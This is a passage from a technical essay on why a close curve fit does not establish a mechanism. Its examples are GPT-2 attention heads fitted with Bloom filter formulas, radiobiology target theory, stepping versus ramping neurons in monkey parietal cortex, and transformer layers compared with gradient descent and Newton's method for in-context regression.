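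Counting trials gives a very different answer. If the Hill curve were right, 150 trials at 50 tokens would produce about 0.5 correct rejections on average, so seeing none is unsurprising. Over all five measurements, assuming 150 trials at each, the observed counts are only about twice as probable under the Weibull curve as under the Hill curve. Letting k vary is no longer justified under this method either, because it makes the counts only about 1.2 times as probable as they are with k = 1. AIC favors an extra parameter only if it makes them more than e (about 2.7) times as probable.

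The 11-point gap in favour of the Bloom filter formula for L3H0, the head that Balogh later reclassified, deserves the same caution.

### Flexibility beyond the parameter count

Two formulas with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how many patterns of data they can match. Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, give a striking example from experiments in which people classify something by combining two kinds of evidence, such as sight and sound. Let θ be the support from one source and λ the support from the other, both between 0 and 1. One model averages them, so that the probability of a given response is (θ + λ)/2. The other, called the fuzzy logical model of perception, multiplies them:

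θλ/(θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ))

The averaging model and the multiplying model both have one parameter for each level of each source, so AIC penalises them equally. Myung and colleagues generated artificial data from the averaging model and tested which model each criterion would select. AIC wrongly selected the multiplying model 51 per cent of the time with a sample size of 20, and 17 per cent of the time with 150. When the data came from the multiplying model, AIC always selected correctly. The multiplying model was flexible enough to fit the averaging model's data, including the noise, and AIC's penalty did not account for that flexibility.

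Their alternative is minimum description length, or MDL, which treats a model as a way of compressing data and prefers the one that gives the shortest total code. The quantity to minimise is

−ln f(y | θ̂) + (q/2) ln(N/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

The first term is small when the model fits the data y well at its best parameter values θ̂. The second grows with the number of parameters q and the sample size N. The third depends on the form of the equation. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how much the predicted data change when the parameters change slightly. Adding it up over all parameter values gives, in effect, the number of distinguishable patterns the model can produce. By this count, the multiplying model can produce about 6,248 times as many patterns as the averaging model.

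MDL selected the averaging model every time that model had produced the data, at both sample sizes. But with the smaller sample, it also selected the averaging model for 11 per cent of the data sets that the multiplying model had produced. In a second comparison, between two models of how people sort objects into categories, the more flexible model covered only about 1.8 times as many patterns, and MDL did little better than AIC. Pitt, Myung and Zhang (2002) developed the method further in *Toward a Method of Selecting Among Computational Models of Cognition* and also tested it on models of perception.

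MDL would probably do little to help choose between the Bloom filter, Weibull and Hill curves for L1H11. Each can pass through any rising pair of rates at 5 and 20 tokens, so they don't differ much in the flexibility that MDL penalizes.

The extreme case is a formula with one parameter that fits everything. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

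can reproduce any list of numbers to any desired accuracy through the choice of α alone, with τ a constant that sets the accuracy. He uses it to draw animals and to produce a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

The trick is easier to see in decimals. Writing the five L1H11 rates one after another as the digits of a single number, with 999 standing in for 100 per cent, gives 0.627973999999999. That number closely approximates the first rate. Multiplying it by 1,000 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.973999999999, which approximates the second. Repeating this step three more times gives the rest. This model has one free parameter and an R² of 0.99997. Its prediction for a sixth measurement is zero, because no digits are left.

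Boué's α works in the same way in binary, and the sine makes the curve smooth. A thousand data points at eight bits each need an α with about 2,400 decimal digits. α then contains all the information in the data, so the formula predicts nothing about new points. He concludes that counting parameters is a doubtful way to measure a model's capacity. Although nobody would propose such a formula as a theory of an attention head, it shows that having only one free parameter guarantees nothing until we know the range of curves that parameter can produce.

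### What a reader needs besides the fit

Roberts and Pashler argue that a good fit does not show three things readers need to know to decide how much to believe a theory: which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any of them was ever likely. They also say they know of no theory supported mainly by good fits that led to demonstrable progress.

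The Bloom filter formula does badly on the first of these. With m and k free, it closely fits every row of Balogh's fixed-length results, including the rows he counted against it. The control heads, with false positives on 100 per cent of trials throughout, match a filter with less than one bit. L0H1 and L0H5, with rates of 0 to 4 per cent, match one with several thousand bits to within a few percentage points. Balogh distinguished L1H11 from the control heads by his judgement about what a capacity curve should look like. That judgement is reasonable, but the fit did not establish it. The formula would have failed only if the false-positive rate had fallen as tokens were added or had levelled off well below 100 per cent.

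Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin with good fits, though it should not end with them. They have a point, since a formula that cannot fit the data can be ruled out, and a search for an algorithm has to start somewhere. But this supports using a fit to choose what to investigate next, whereas Roberts and Pashler objected to using it as the evidence itself. MDL is a more substantial answer because it keeps the fit and subtracts a measured amount for flexibility, but it addresses only the first of the three omissions.

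Research on power laws went through a similar correction on a larger scale. A quantity follows a power law if the frequency of values of size x is proportional to x^(−α), as researchers have proposed for city populations and earthquake sizes. A power law is a straight line when plotted with logarithms on both axes, and for years researchers fitted such lines by least squares and took a high R² as confirmation. But other distributions also look nearly straight on such a plot, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

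Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a stricter procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). A researcher first estimates α by maximum likelihood, then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and checks whether the real data lie further from the curve than the artificial ones usually do. Finally, the researcher compares the power law with specific alternatives. Clauset and his colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that others had described as power laws. Some failed the check against artificial data, and for many that passed, an alternative such as the log-normal was still plausible. Unlike R², the procedure uses the theory itself to determine how much error to expect.

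### Turning a fit into a test

Meehl (1967) argued that better measurement usually makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physical theory that passes the harder test therefore has more support. In psychology, the theory predicts only that some difference exists, and a precise enough experiment will nearly always find one. When a formula has free parameters, better measurement can leave the difficulty of the test unchanged. Ten thousand more trials at 5 and 20 tokens would make the L1H11 measurements far more accurate, but the test would be no harder, because the curve can fit any values at those two points.

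A close fit is stronger evidence when the parameters are fixed beforehand. The keys of head L1H11 have 64 entries, which is the only independent reason to expect a particular capacity. The head misses the rates of a 64-bit filter with two hash functions by 61 percentage points at 5 tokens and 75 at 20. A match would have been remarkable, because nothing was adjusted to produce it. Lowering m, the number of bits, to 5 makes the curve fit, but there is no independent reason to expect that value.

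It also helps to measure where rival curves disagree, which for L1H11 means small numbers of tokens. With the parameters already fitted, the three curves give these false positive rates:

| Curve | 1 token | 2 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | 20.7% | 34.9% | 84.7% |
| Weibull | 19.5% | 34.1% | 84.9% |
| Hill | 4.6% | 18.2% | 88.6% |

At one token, 150 trials would separate the Hill curve from the other two, since the gap of 15 or 16 points is more than four standard errors. Separating the Bloom filter and Weibull curves would take about 5,000 trials. That is feasible on a model as small as GPT-2 small, but the Weibull curve could then be refitted to the new data and might well fit as closely as the Bloom filter curve. If k is really 1, the two curves are identical and no number of trials can separate them.

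New data test the formula only if they could have contradicted it. If the formula were fitted to the first two L1H11 points, it would predict the other three well, but any curve that rises to 100 per cent would do nearly as well. Balogh's similarity experiment is a more demanding test. The fitted formula predicts that a single stored word will cause a false positive for about 20 per cent of new words. When Balogh replaced a repeated word with one at a cosine similarity of 0.4, L1H11 gave a false positive for 1 per cent of the replacements. The conditions differ, because his sentences were much shorter than the 200-token sequences used for the capacity curve, but the formula has no term for sequence length or similarity.

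## Different mechanisms that produce the same curve

A head that compares a new token with each earlier token separately can produce L1H11's error curve without any shared array of bits. Suppose each earlier token has a probability q of resembling the new one closely enough to trigger attention, independently of the others. The head avoids a false positive only if none of the n earlier tokens matches, which has probability (1 − q)^n. Its false positive rate is therefore

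p = 1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−qn)

This is the Bloom filter formula with k = 1 and m = 1/q. The formulas agree because both processes give a new token n independent chances of a false positive. Each item stored in a filter with one hash function has a 1/m chance of setting the bit that the new item hashes to, and each earlier token in a head that matches by similarity has a chance q of being close enough to the new token to count as a match.

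With q = 0.18, the exact formula gives 62.9 per cent at 5 tokens, 98.1 at 20 and 100 at 50, close to the 62.7, 97.3 and 100 per cent that Balogh measured for L1H11. Fitting the exponential version gives an m of about 5.1 instead of 1/0.18, or 5.6, because the approximation is rough when q is this large. The Weibull and Hill curves also fit these measurements, but they only describe the shape, whereas a head could match by similarity using its ordinary queries and keys.

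Balogh's threshold of 0.1 applies to the total attention that the prefix receives, so a false positive can occur without a single good match. If each earlier token receives 0.006 of the attention, five tokens receive 0.03 in total, but 20 receive 0.12, which exceeds the threshold. New tokens would differ in how much attention they give to unrelated words, so the error rate would climb gradually as the prefix grew and more new tokens passed the threshold.

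### Measurements that would separate the processes

The processes differ in which new tokens cause errors and in whether one earlier token is enough to cause an error by itself.

| Process | New tokens that cause errors | Is one earlier token enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter, one hash function | Any that share a bit with a stored token, whatever they mean | Yes |
| Bloom filter, several hash functions | Any whose bits are all 1 | Rarely |
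| Match by similarity | Those close to an earlier token | Yes |
| Many weak matches | Those that spread attention widely | No |

A researcher could take a token that caused a false positive among 20 others and present it again with each of the 20 alone. If one of them is enough to cause the false positive, the remaining candidates are a filter with one hash function and a mechanism that matches words by similarity. These two confuse different pairs of words. With similarity matching, "queen" may be close to both "king" and "bee" even though "king" and "bee" are not close to each other. With one hash function, any two words that share a bit with "queen" also share it with each other.

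Balogh's similarity experiment counts against the simple matching process as well as hashing. Synonyms in GPT-2 have an average similarity of only 0.4 to 0.5, and L1H11 gave false positives for 15 per cent of them. If q were 0.18, L1H11 would confuse unrelated words more often than synonyms. If q is instead about 1 per cent, L1H11's rate at a similarity of 0.4, five earlier tokens would produce errors 5 per cent of the time rather than 63 per cent.

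Many weak matches would explain both results, because unrelated words could each draw too little attention to pass the threshold alone but enough to pass it together. The two experiments also differed in other ways. In the fixed-length test, Balogh filled the unused positions with padding, so sequences with more distinct tokens had less padding. A head that gives ordinary words more attention than padding could therefore produce a rising curve. Padding is probably not the whole explanation, since L1H11 gave similar fitted values (m about 6.4 and k = 0.91) when the sequences grew longer with the number of distinct tokens.

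### The number of targets in a cell

Radiobiologists spent decades with almost the same formula. Target theory, which James Crowther first applied in 1924, treats radiation as a stream of random projectiles and parts of the cell as targets. Let D0 be the dose that gives a target one hit on average. At dose D, the target escapes with probability e^(−D/D0). If a cell has N targets and dies only when radiation has hit all of them, the fraction of cells that survive is

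S = 1 − (1 − e^(−D/D0))^N

The term after the minus sign is the Bloom filter formula, with the dose in place of the number of stored items, N in place of k, and D0 in place of m/k. A filter wrongly accepts an item when earlier items have set all k of its bits, and a cell dies when radiation has hit all N of its targets.

The curve for N greater than 1, plotted with survival on a logarithmic scale, begins with a flat shoulder and then becomes a straight line. At high doses S is close to N·e^(−D/D0), so the straight part, extended back to zero dose, meets the vertical axis at N.

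Radiobiologists at first thought N counted real structures. *Discussions on target theory* (Nomiya, 2013) reports that Kimball Atwood and Amos Norman specified in 1949 that radiation had to hit each of n particles in the organism at least once. In *Action of X-Rays on Mammalian Cells*, Puck and Marcus (1956) irradiated single cells of HeLa, a line of human cancer cells, and obtained what they called a "typical 2 hit curve". According to Nomiya, their equation included the number of sets of chromosomes in the cell, which they set to 2. They also presented evidence, which they said was not proof, that the lethal damage was genetic and might be located in the chromosomes. The 2 therefore had an obvious physical interpretation, much as L3H0's fitted m of 59 seemed to correspond to the 64 entries in its keys.

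This interpretation did not last. Parker (1957), in *A Generalization of Target Models of Survival*, built a model of successive stages of damage that included the hit and target theories as special cases, and used it to point out that their fits to data were not unique. By 1968, when Kellerer and Hug published *Random Factors in the Survival Curve*, radiobiologists had renamed N the "extrapolation number", because it was "not a number of targets at all". Kellerer and Hug called the formulas relics without any concrete meaning. They showed that N depends on the few cells that survive the highest doses, so it can change in ways that a real number of targets should not. In one experiment on HeLa cells, replacing the culture medium after seven days altered this part of the curve, and therefore N, while most of the cells responded as before.

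The formula does work for clumps of cells. A clump of N cells can still form a colony unless radiation kills all N, and a researcher can count the cells under a microscope. Kellerer writes in *Models of Cellular Radiation Action* that, apart from this nearly trivial case, no fit of the formula has led anyone to identify the corresponding number of critical structures.

Kellerer also showed that ordinary variation between cells consistently makes the apparent number of hits too low. He simulated 100 cells that each died after three hits. When he gave the cells different sizes, so that some were easier to hit than others, the shoulder shrank. Researchers had usually assumed that such variation would average out.

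Variation between tokens could also produce L1H11's fractional k. Suppose half of the new tokens match each earlier token with probability 0.14 and the other half with probability 0.23. The false positive rate then averages 62.9 per cent with 5 earlier tokens and 97.3 per cent with 20. The Bloom filter formula fits these rates with a k of about 0.84, even though no hash functions are involved.

In radiobiology, one rival mechanism was repair. *Mathematical models of radiation action on living cells* (Bodgi, Canet and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that Dudley Goodhead proposed in 1985, in which cells repair the damage from low doses but run short of repair enzymes at high ones. This produces a shoulder without multiple targets. Bodgi and colleagues doubt this mechanism because one gray, the standard unit of dose, causes only a few dozen double-strand breaks in a cell's DNA, and the cell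 has at least 10,000 molecules of each repair protein. But repair in general explains why spreading the same dose over a longer time makes the shoulder smaller, since cells repair some of the damage while the irradiation continues. The target formula can't explain this effect because it has no term for time.

It also fails at low doses. For N greater than 1, the formula predicts a curve that starts out level, but most mammalian cells start dying at a measurable rate from the smallest doses. Since the 1980s radiobiologists have preferred the linear-quadratic formula, S = e^(−αD − βD²), which fits better and helps doctors plan radiotherapy. Researchers have attributed the squared term to pairs of particle tracks and to pairs of single-strand breaks in DNA. Bodgi and colleagues reject both explanations because two tracks or two breaks would almost never be close enough together at the relevant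 doses. They conclude that the biological meaning of α and β is unknown.

Kellerer and Hug found a way to learn something about mechanism from the shape of the curve. They treated the curve as the distribution of the dose that kills a cell, and divided the square of its mean by its variance. For cells that die after exactly h independent hits, this ratio is h. Other sources of randomness can only spread the distribution out, so the ratio is a lower limit on the average number of independent events that must combine to kill a cell. For mammalian cells under X-rays or similar radiation, they found that the limit was more than four. This rules out every mechanism that needs fewer events, but doesn't show which of the remaining mechanisms is correct. L1H11's curve is close to a plain exponential, for which the limit is one.

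### Ramps and steps in the parietal cortex

Neuroscientists have disputed a similar inference for more than a decade, in research on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey's parietal cortex. Many neurons there fire before the eyes move to a particular part of the visual field, called the neuron's response field. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of flickering dots, some of which move together to the left or right, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets.

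The sequential test is a textbook procedure for such decisions. For each new piece of evidence, the observer computes how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. Once the total reaches an upper or lower bound, the observer chooses the corresponding hypothesis. On average the total climbs in a straight line, and stronger evidence makes the line steeper. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) concluded that parietal neurons approximate this procedure.

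The average firing rates of LIP neurons look like a running total of the evidence. They rise before the monkey chooses the target in the response field, and they rise faster when more dots move together. According to the review *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, researchers took the firing rate to directly represent the accumulated evidence.

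Averaged across trials, sudden steps in a neuron's firing rate can produce the same ramp as a gradual increase. For example, a hypothetical neuron might jump from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a different moment on each of five trials.

| | 0 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Trial 2 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
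| Trial 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Trial 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Trial 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |

A neuron whose firing rate jumps from 10 to 30 at a different time on each trial can have exactly the same average as one whose rate rises smoothly from 10 to 30 on every trial. If stronger motion made the jumps come earlier, the averaged ramp would be steeper too.

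Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, compared the two possibilities on single trials. In their ramping model, a neuron's underlying firing rate drifts towards a bound with random fluctuations (drift-diffusion). In their stepping model, the rate jumps once, at a random time, from an undecided level to a high or low one. They fitted both models to the spikes of 40 neurons whose average firing rates ramped. The stepping model described 31 of them better. A criterion that penalises flexibility gave strong evidence for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

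Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well, with an R² of 0.94 for stepping and 0.78 for ramping. They differed more on the variance between trials, where R² was 0.40 for stepping and −0.49 for ramping, which is worse than a flat line. The direction of the inferred steps also predicted the monkey's choices better than the spike count did, although Latimer and colleagues had fitted the model without the choices.

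Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in a published comment on the paper, argued that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could jump at any time, while the ramping model had to start accumulating at a fixed moment in every trial. They estimated from the monkey's accuracy that it used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of evidence, although the dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. A short ramp that starts at an unpredictable time looks much like a step. They also pointed out that in Latimer and colleagues' own simulations, the analysis could favour stepping even when the ramping model had generated the data.

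Shadlen and colleagues had more direct evidence from other experiments. When a monkey received its evidence as a series of shapes, the firing rate moved up or down by a graded amount after each one. If every neuron stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, since more neurons would already have stepped, but the effect did not diminish. When monkeys responded as soon as they had decided, firing rates on slow trials rose gradually instead of staying at a neutral level until the end.

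In 2019 David Zoltowski, Latimer and others gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and let the firing rate level off as the underlying signal grew. With these changes, the ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. For many of those neurons, the fitted ramp fluctuated so strongly that it was hard to distinguish from a step.

Better recordings let researchers follow neural activity during single decisions. Neurons with the same response field are scattered through LIP, which had made it hard to record many of them together (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, 2025). In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues used probes that recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once, in eight sessions with two monkeys. They combined the neurons' activity into one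 signal per trial. The signals wandered up and down and spread apart over time, as drift-diffusion predicts. One method of combining the activity used weights fitted to a straight ramp, which might have favoured a ramping result, but a plain average over the neurons whose response fields covered the target gave similar signals.

Steinemann and colleagues also found that the variance of the signal, and the correlations between its values at different times, were close to those of diffusion. But a signal that moves in steps can also produce these results. Suppose a signal starts at zero and jumps once by a fixed amount, up or down with equal probability, at a time chosen uniformly at random from the interval. Its variance grows in proportion to time, and its correlations are exactly those of unbounded diffusion. The shape of the individual signals is better evidence, because a signal that jumps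 once can take only three values, and the recorded signals moved through many.

But each recorded signal was still an average over neurons. If the neurons step at different moments within a trial, their average can climb gradually for the same reason the average over trials does. Latimer and colleagues had raised this possibility, and the modelling study *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* (2022) notes that stepping neurons can produce ramping activity in the population.

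The evidence for drift-diffusion in populations of neurons is now strong, and *eLife* called Steinemann and colleagues' evidence convincing. How individual neurons produce the signal is less settled, although the graded responses to shapes are hard to explain with a single step per neuron. Researchers are now also studying how general the signal is. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) tests whether LIP represents decisions differently when monkeys are trained to use one eye movement to report that they have decided and a later one to report what they decided.

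The original interpretation of the ramps may therefore have been largely right, but the averages alone could not have established it. LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from LIP, also have similar average activity in this task, but *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) found different processes in the two areas on single trials.

### Information lost before the fit

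Averages, thresholds and saturation all discard differences between mechanisms, and fitting the curve more carefully cannot recover them. A neuron that averages 18 spikes per second might fire at 18 on every trial, or at 10 on some trials and 30 on others. Balogh's false positive rates are also averages, and he reduced each number to yes or no before averaging. A head that gives the prefix 0.12 of its attention on 63 per cent of trials has the same false positive rate as one that gives it 0.9 on as many trials, even though the second responds much more strongly.

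Thresholds can also make related processes look independent. Balogh tested whether the heads make their errors on different tokens, as separate hash functions would. He used the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The average between heads was 0.13, which he took as a sign of largely independent decisions. But suppose L0H1 and L1H11 computed the same similarity score and differed only in their thresholds. L1H11 would then make every error that L0H1 makes. Yet at their error rates for 5 tokens in the fixed-length test, 1.3 and 62.7 per cent, phi would be only 0.09. The rates may differ for the 600 tokens in Balogh's correlation analysis, but phi is always low when one head rarely makes errors and the other often does.

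Saturation hides further differences. If each earlier token matches with probability 0.18, a new token has on average 9 matches among 50 tokens and 32 among 180, but the false positive rate is 100 per cent in both cases. In Balogh's test, L1H11, L3H0 and the control heads all have the same rate from 50 tokens upwards. On Wikipedia text, however, L1H11 favours repeated tokens noticeably more than L3H0 does.

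Neuroscientists needed new probes to see what averaging had hidden. For an attention head, a researcher only has to save the attention at every position on every trial, before applying any threshold. This data would show whether L1H11's errors come from one similar token or from many weak matches. Balogh has published his code and raw attention data.

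## Matching a transformer layer by layer to gradient descent and Newton's method

When an algorithm improves its answer step by step, researchers can compare more than a single error curve. A transformer also works in steps, one per layer, so they can check whether the answer available at each layer matches the algorithm's answer after some number of steps. They have mostly done this for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For instance, a language model given a few English words with their French translations can often translate the next word in the list.

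### Linear regression as a test bed

Nobody knows the correct algorithm for most language tasks, so in 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues studied linear regression, which has several textbook algorithms. Each input sequence contains examples (x, y), where x is a list of numbers and y is their weighted sum. The weights, written w, are the same for every example in a sequence but new for each sequence. The sequence ends with a query, an x without its y, and the model has to predict the missing y. It can't memorise w during training, so it has to work w out from the examples or predict y in some equivalent way.

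The standard solution is to fit w to the examples by least squares, which for this task has an exact formula,

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the example inputs and y lists their targets. Gradient descent approaches the same w gradually. It starts from a guess, usually zero, and repeatedly moves w a short way in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

w ← w − (η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

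Here N is the number of examples and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The transformers that Garg and colleagues trained predicted about as well as least squares. We can't tell from this which algorithm the transformers used, because gradient descent, Newton's method and the exact formula all end at the same w.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that make a single attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. The layer has no softmax, so the head multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. Each example's token holds both its x and its y, while the query's token holds its x and a zero in place of y.

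If gradient descent starts from w = 0, the weights are simple. The query and key matrices keep x and discard y, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix discards x and returns −y. The output matrix multiplies the total by η/N.

With the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the true w is 2, so the right answer for a query with x = 3 is 6. Starting from w = 0, gradient descent adds (0 − 2) × 1 and (0 − 4) × 2 to get −10. With η = 0.2, it multiplies this sum by 0.2/2 to get −1 and subtracts that from 0, so the new w is 1 and the prediction for the query is 3.

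The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing w. The query's scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is therefore −6 − 24 = −30. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −3, which the layer adds to the zero in the query's token. The model reverses the sign of that entry to output 3.

The layer also updates the examples' targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain when w is 1. An identical second layer can therefore take the next step, moving the prediction to 4.5, as gradient descent does when it moves w from 1 to 1.5. The internal states that correspond to the algorithm's variables are these remaining errors, since w itself does not appear in the network.

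### Comparing trained weights with the construction

The construction shows only what a layer could do. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on sequences of ten examples, each with a ten-number input, and drew new tasks at every training step. They then compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, with a tuned learning rate, on 10,000 new tasks. The two had the same loss, or average squared error. Each predicts by multiplying the query by a weight vector that depends on the examples, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors was almost 1.

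Different algorithms could still have produced this agreement, so the researchers also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. A layer's behaviour depends on two matrix products, one that determines the scores and one that determines what the head adds to the token. Doubling one product and halving the other leaves the layer's output unchanged, so they first rescaled the trained weights. The rescaled matrices looked just like the constructed ones. A layer built from the average of the trained and constructed weights also had the same loss as the trained layer and the constructed layer.

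Averaging weights is a demanding test, because averaging two networks that do the same thing in different ways usually produces one that does it badly. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b multiplies it by 6 if a = 1 and b = 6, or if a = 6 and b = 1. Averaging these two networks gives a = b = 3.5, which multiplies the input by 12.25.

Equal losses show only that two procedures are equally accurate on average, and equal predictions show that they agree on the inputs tested. A single layer's weights determine everything it computes on every input, so if they match the weights that implement the algorithm, the layer cannot be using a different mechanism.

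It does leave room for another name. One gradient step from zero predicts

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

which is also a form of kernel smoothing, a method that adds up the known targets after weighting each by the similarity of its input to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but consider the kernel view limited, because it comes from looking at only one layer. When there are several, each can work on the errors that the previous one left, as gradient descent does.

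### Deeper networks and GD++

Deeper networks matched the construction less neatly. A model that applied the same layer twice was more accurate than two steps of gradient descent. To match it, von Oswald and colleagues had to extend the algorithm, and they called the result GD++. Along with each gradient step, GD++ transforms the inputs by

x ← (I − γXᵀX) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and γ is an extra free parameter.

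The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of XᵀX measure the variation in each direction, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number. GD++ turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². In tasks with 100 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from about 2.9 to 17.2, and the γ found in the trained weights was 0.029. The formula then narrows the range to between 2.4 and 5.1, which lowers the condition number from 6.0 to 2.1.

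For the model that repeated one layer, averaging the trained weights with those of GD++ still worked. A model with five different layers also agreed closely with GD++, but only after the researchers tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. Averaging its weights with those of GD++ raised the loss. The evidence for five layers is therefore that the predictions match after ten parameters are fitted, which is much weaker than the evidence for one layer.

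Restoring the softmax also made the match less close. In the two-example case, it would turn the scores of 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95, which are no longer proportional to the dot products. A single softmax head could not reach the accuracy of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because training made one cancel most of the distortion from the other.

The experiments by Von Oswald and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms. Their networks trained only on regression, and other researchers later proved that a form of gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on that task. Successful training therefore had to end at something like the construction. A language model trains on text, has softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, and receives no tokens that pair an x with a y. Von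 Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and researchers who later examined pretrained language models found a much poorer match.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that, even within regression, the algorithm that trained transformers matched best depended on the number of layers and the noise in the data. It could be gradient descent, exact least squares or ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the coefficients small, which helps when the targets are noisy. Akyürek and colleagues also showed how to set a transformer's weights so that a chain of layers performs a gradient step, but von Oswald and colleagues objected that it was unclear whether training ever finds those weights.

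### Newton's method in a 12-layer model

If each layer takes one gradient step, a 12-layer model can take only 12. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that this is far too few to explain how quickly such a model's predictions improve. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer on sequences of up to 40 examples, each with a 20-number input.

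Their main alternative was iterative Newton's method, which approximates the inverse matrix in the least squares formula. With S standing for XᵀX, it starts from some matrix M and repeats

M ← 2M − MSM

Newton's method estimates the weights at each iteration as w = MXᵀy. When x is a single number, so are M and S, and each iteration squares the error 1 − MS. An error of 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and then 0.03. Gradient descent might instead multiply the error by 0.9 at each step, and would then need 32 steps to reach 0.03.

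A transformer normally produces a prediction only after its last layer. To get one from every layer, Fu and colleagues retrained the readout, the final step that turns the model's vector into a prediction, separately for each layer and left the other weights unchanged. They computed the cosine similarity between the layer's prediction errors along each sequence and those of an algorithm after k steps. For each layer, they chose the k that gave the highest similarity.

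Layers 3 to 9 best matched about 2, 5, 8, 10, 14, 16 and 20 Newton iterations, or roughly three more per layer. The last few layers added little, because by then both the model and Newton's method had nearly reached the least squares solution. For four of the layers, the table gives the smallest number of steps that reached the highest similarity, with the similarity in brackets. It includes conjugate gradient, which chooses each direction to avoid undoing the progress of earlier steps. For gradient descent, the researchers recorded similarities only every 50 steps.

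| Layer | Newton's method | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 7 (0.957) | 50 (0.946) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 12 (0.982) | 200–250 (0.974) |
| 8 | 16 (0.988) | 24 (0.990) | 400 (0.982) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 (0.994) | 900 (0.986) |

At each of these layers, Newton's method matches the model only slightly better than gradient descent does, and slightly worse than conjugate gradient, so the closeness of the match is little reason to favour it. Fu and colleagues argue instead from the number of steps. If the model were running Newton's method, each middle layer would do about the same amount of work, whereas with gradient descent layer 9 alone would take about 500 steps.

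They repeated the experiment with inputs that vary 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent must take small steps on such data to avoid overshooting in the directions with large variation, so each step might remove only about 1 per cent of the error in the other directions. The directions also changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not learn a single correction and apply it to every sequence. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on the easier data.

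### What step matching leaves free

Choosing the best k for each layer adds one free parameter per layer. The predictions of the model and of every algorithm in the table start out poor and end near those of least squares. Each algorithm is therefore likely to come close to a given layer's prediction at some point.

The retrained readouts also make the comparison more flexible. Each is fitted to make the best linear prediction from a layer's vectors, but the model never trained with that readout, and its later layers may use quite different information in the same vectors. A good prediction at layer 6 shows that the layer's vectors contain the information needed to make it, but not that the model computes that prediction as a step toward its final one.

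The pattern of the chosen steps is less adjustable, because nothing in the method forces the best-matching number of Newton iterations to rise in a nearly straight line over seven layers. The comparison can also give a different result for a different network. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same task. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and its errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which updates w after each example.

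Even so, it may be impossible to distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent by predictions alone. If Newton's method starts with M = ηI and gradient descent takes steps of the form w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy), both leave an error that is a power of I − ηS, and Newton's estimate after k iterations equals gradient descent's estimate after 2ᵏ steps. Fu and colleagues started Newton's method from a multiple of S instead, so their two sequences of estimates do not coincide in this way, but the example shows that the conclusion depends on the premise that a layer cannot take hundreds of gradient steps. That premise is very plausible, and a layer that found a shortcut to the same result would no longer be running ordinary gradient descent. But the experiment did not measure what a layer can compute.

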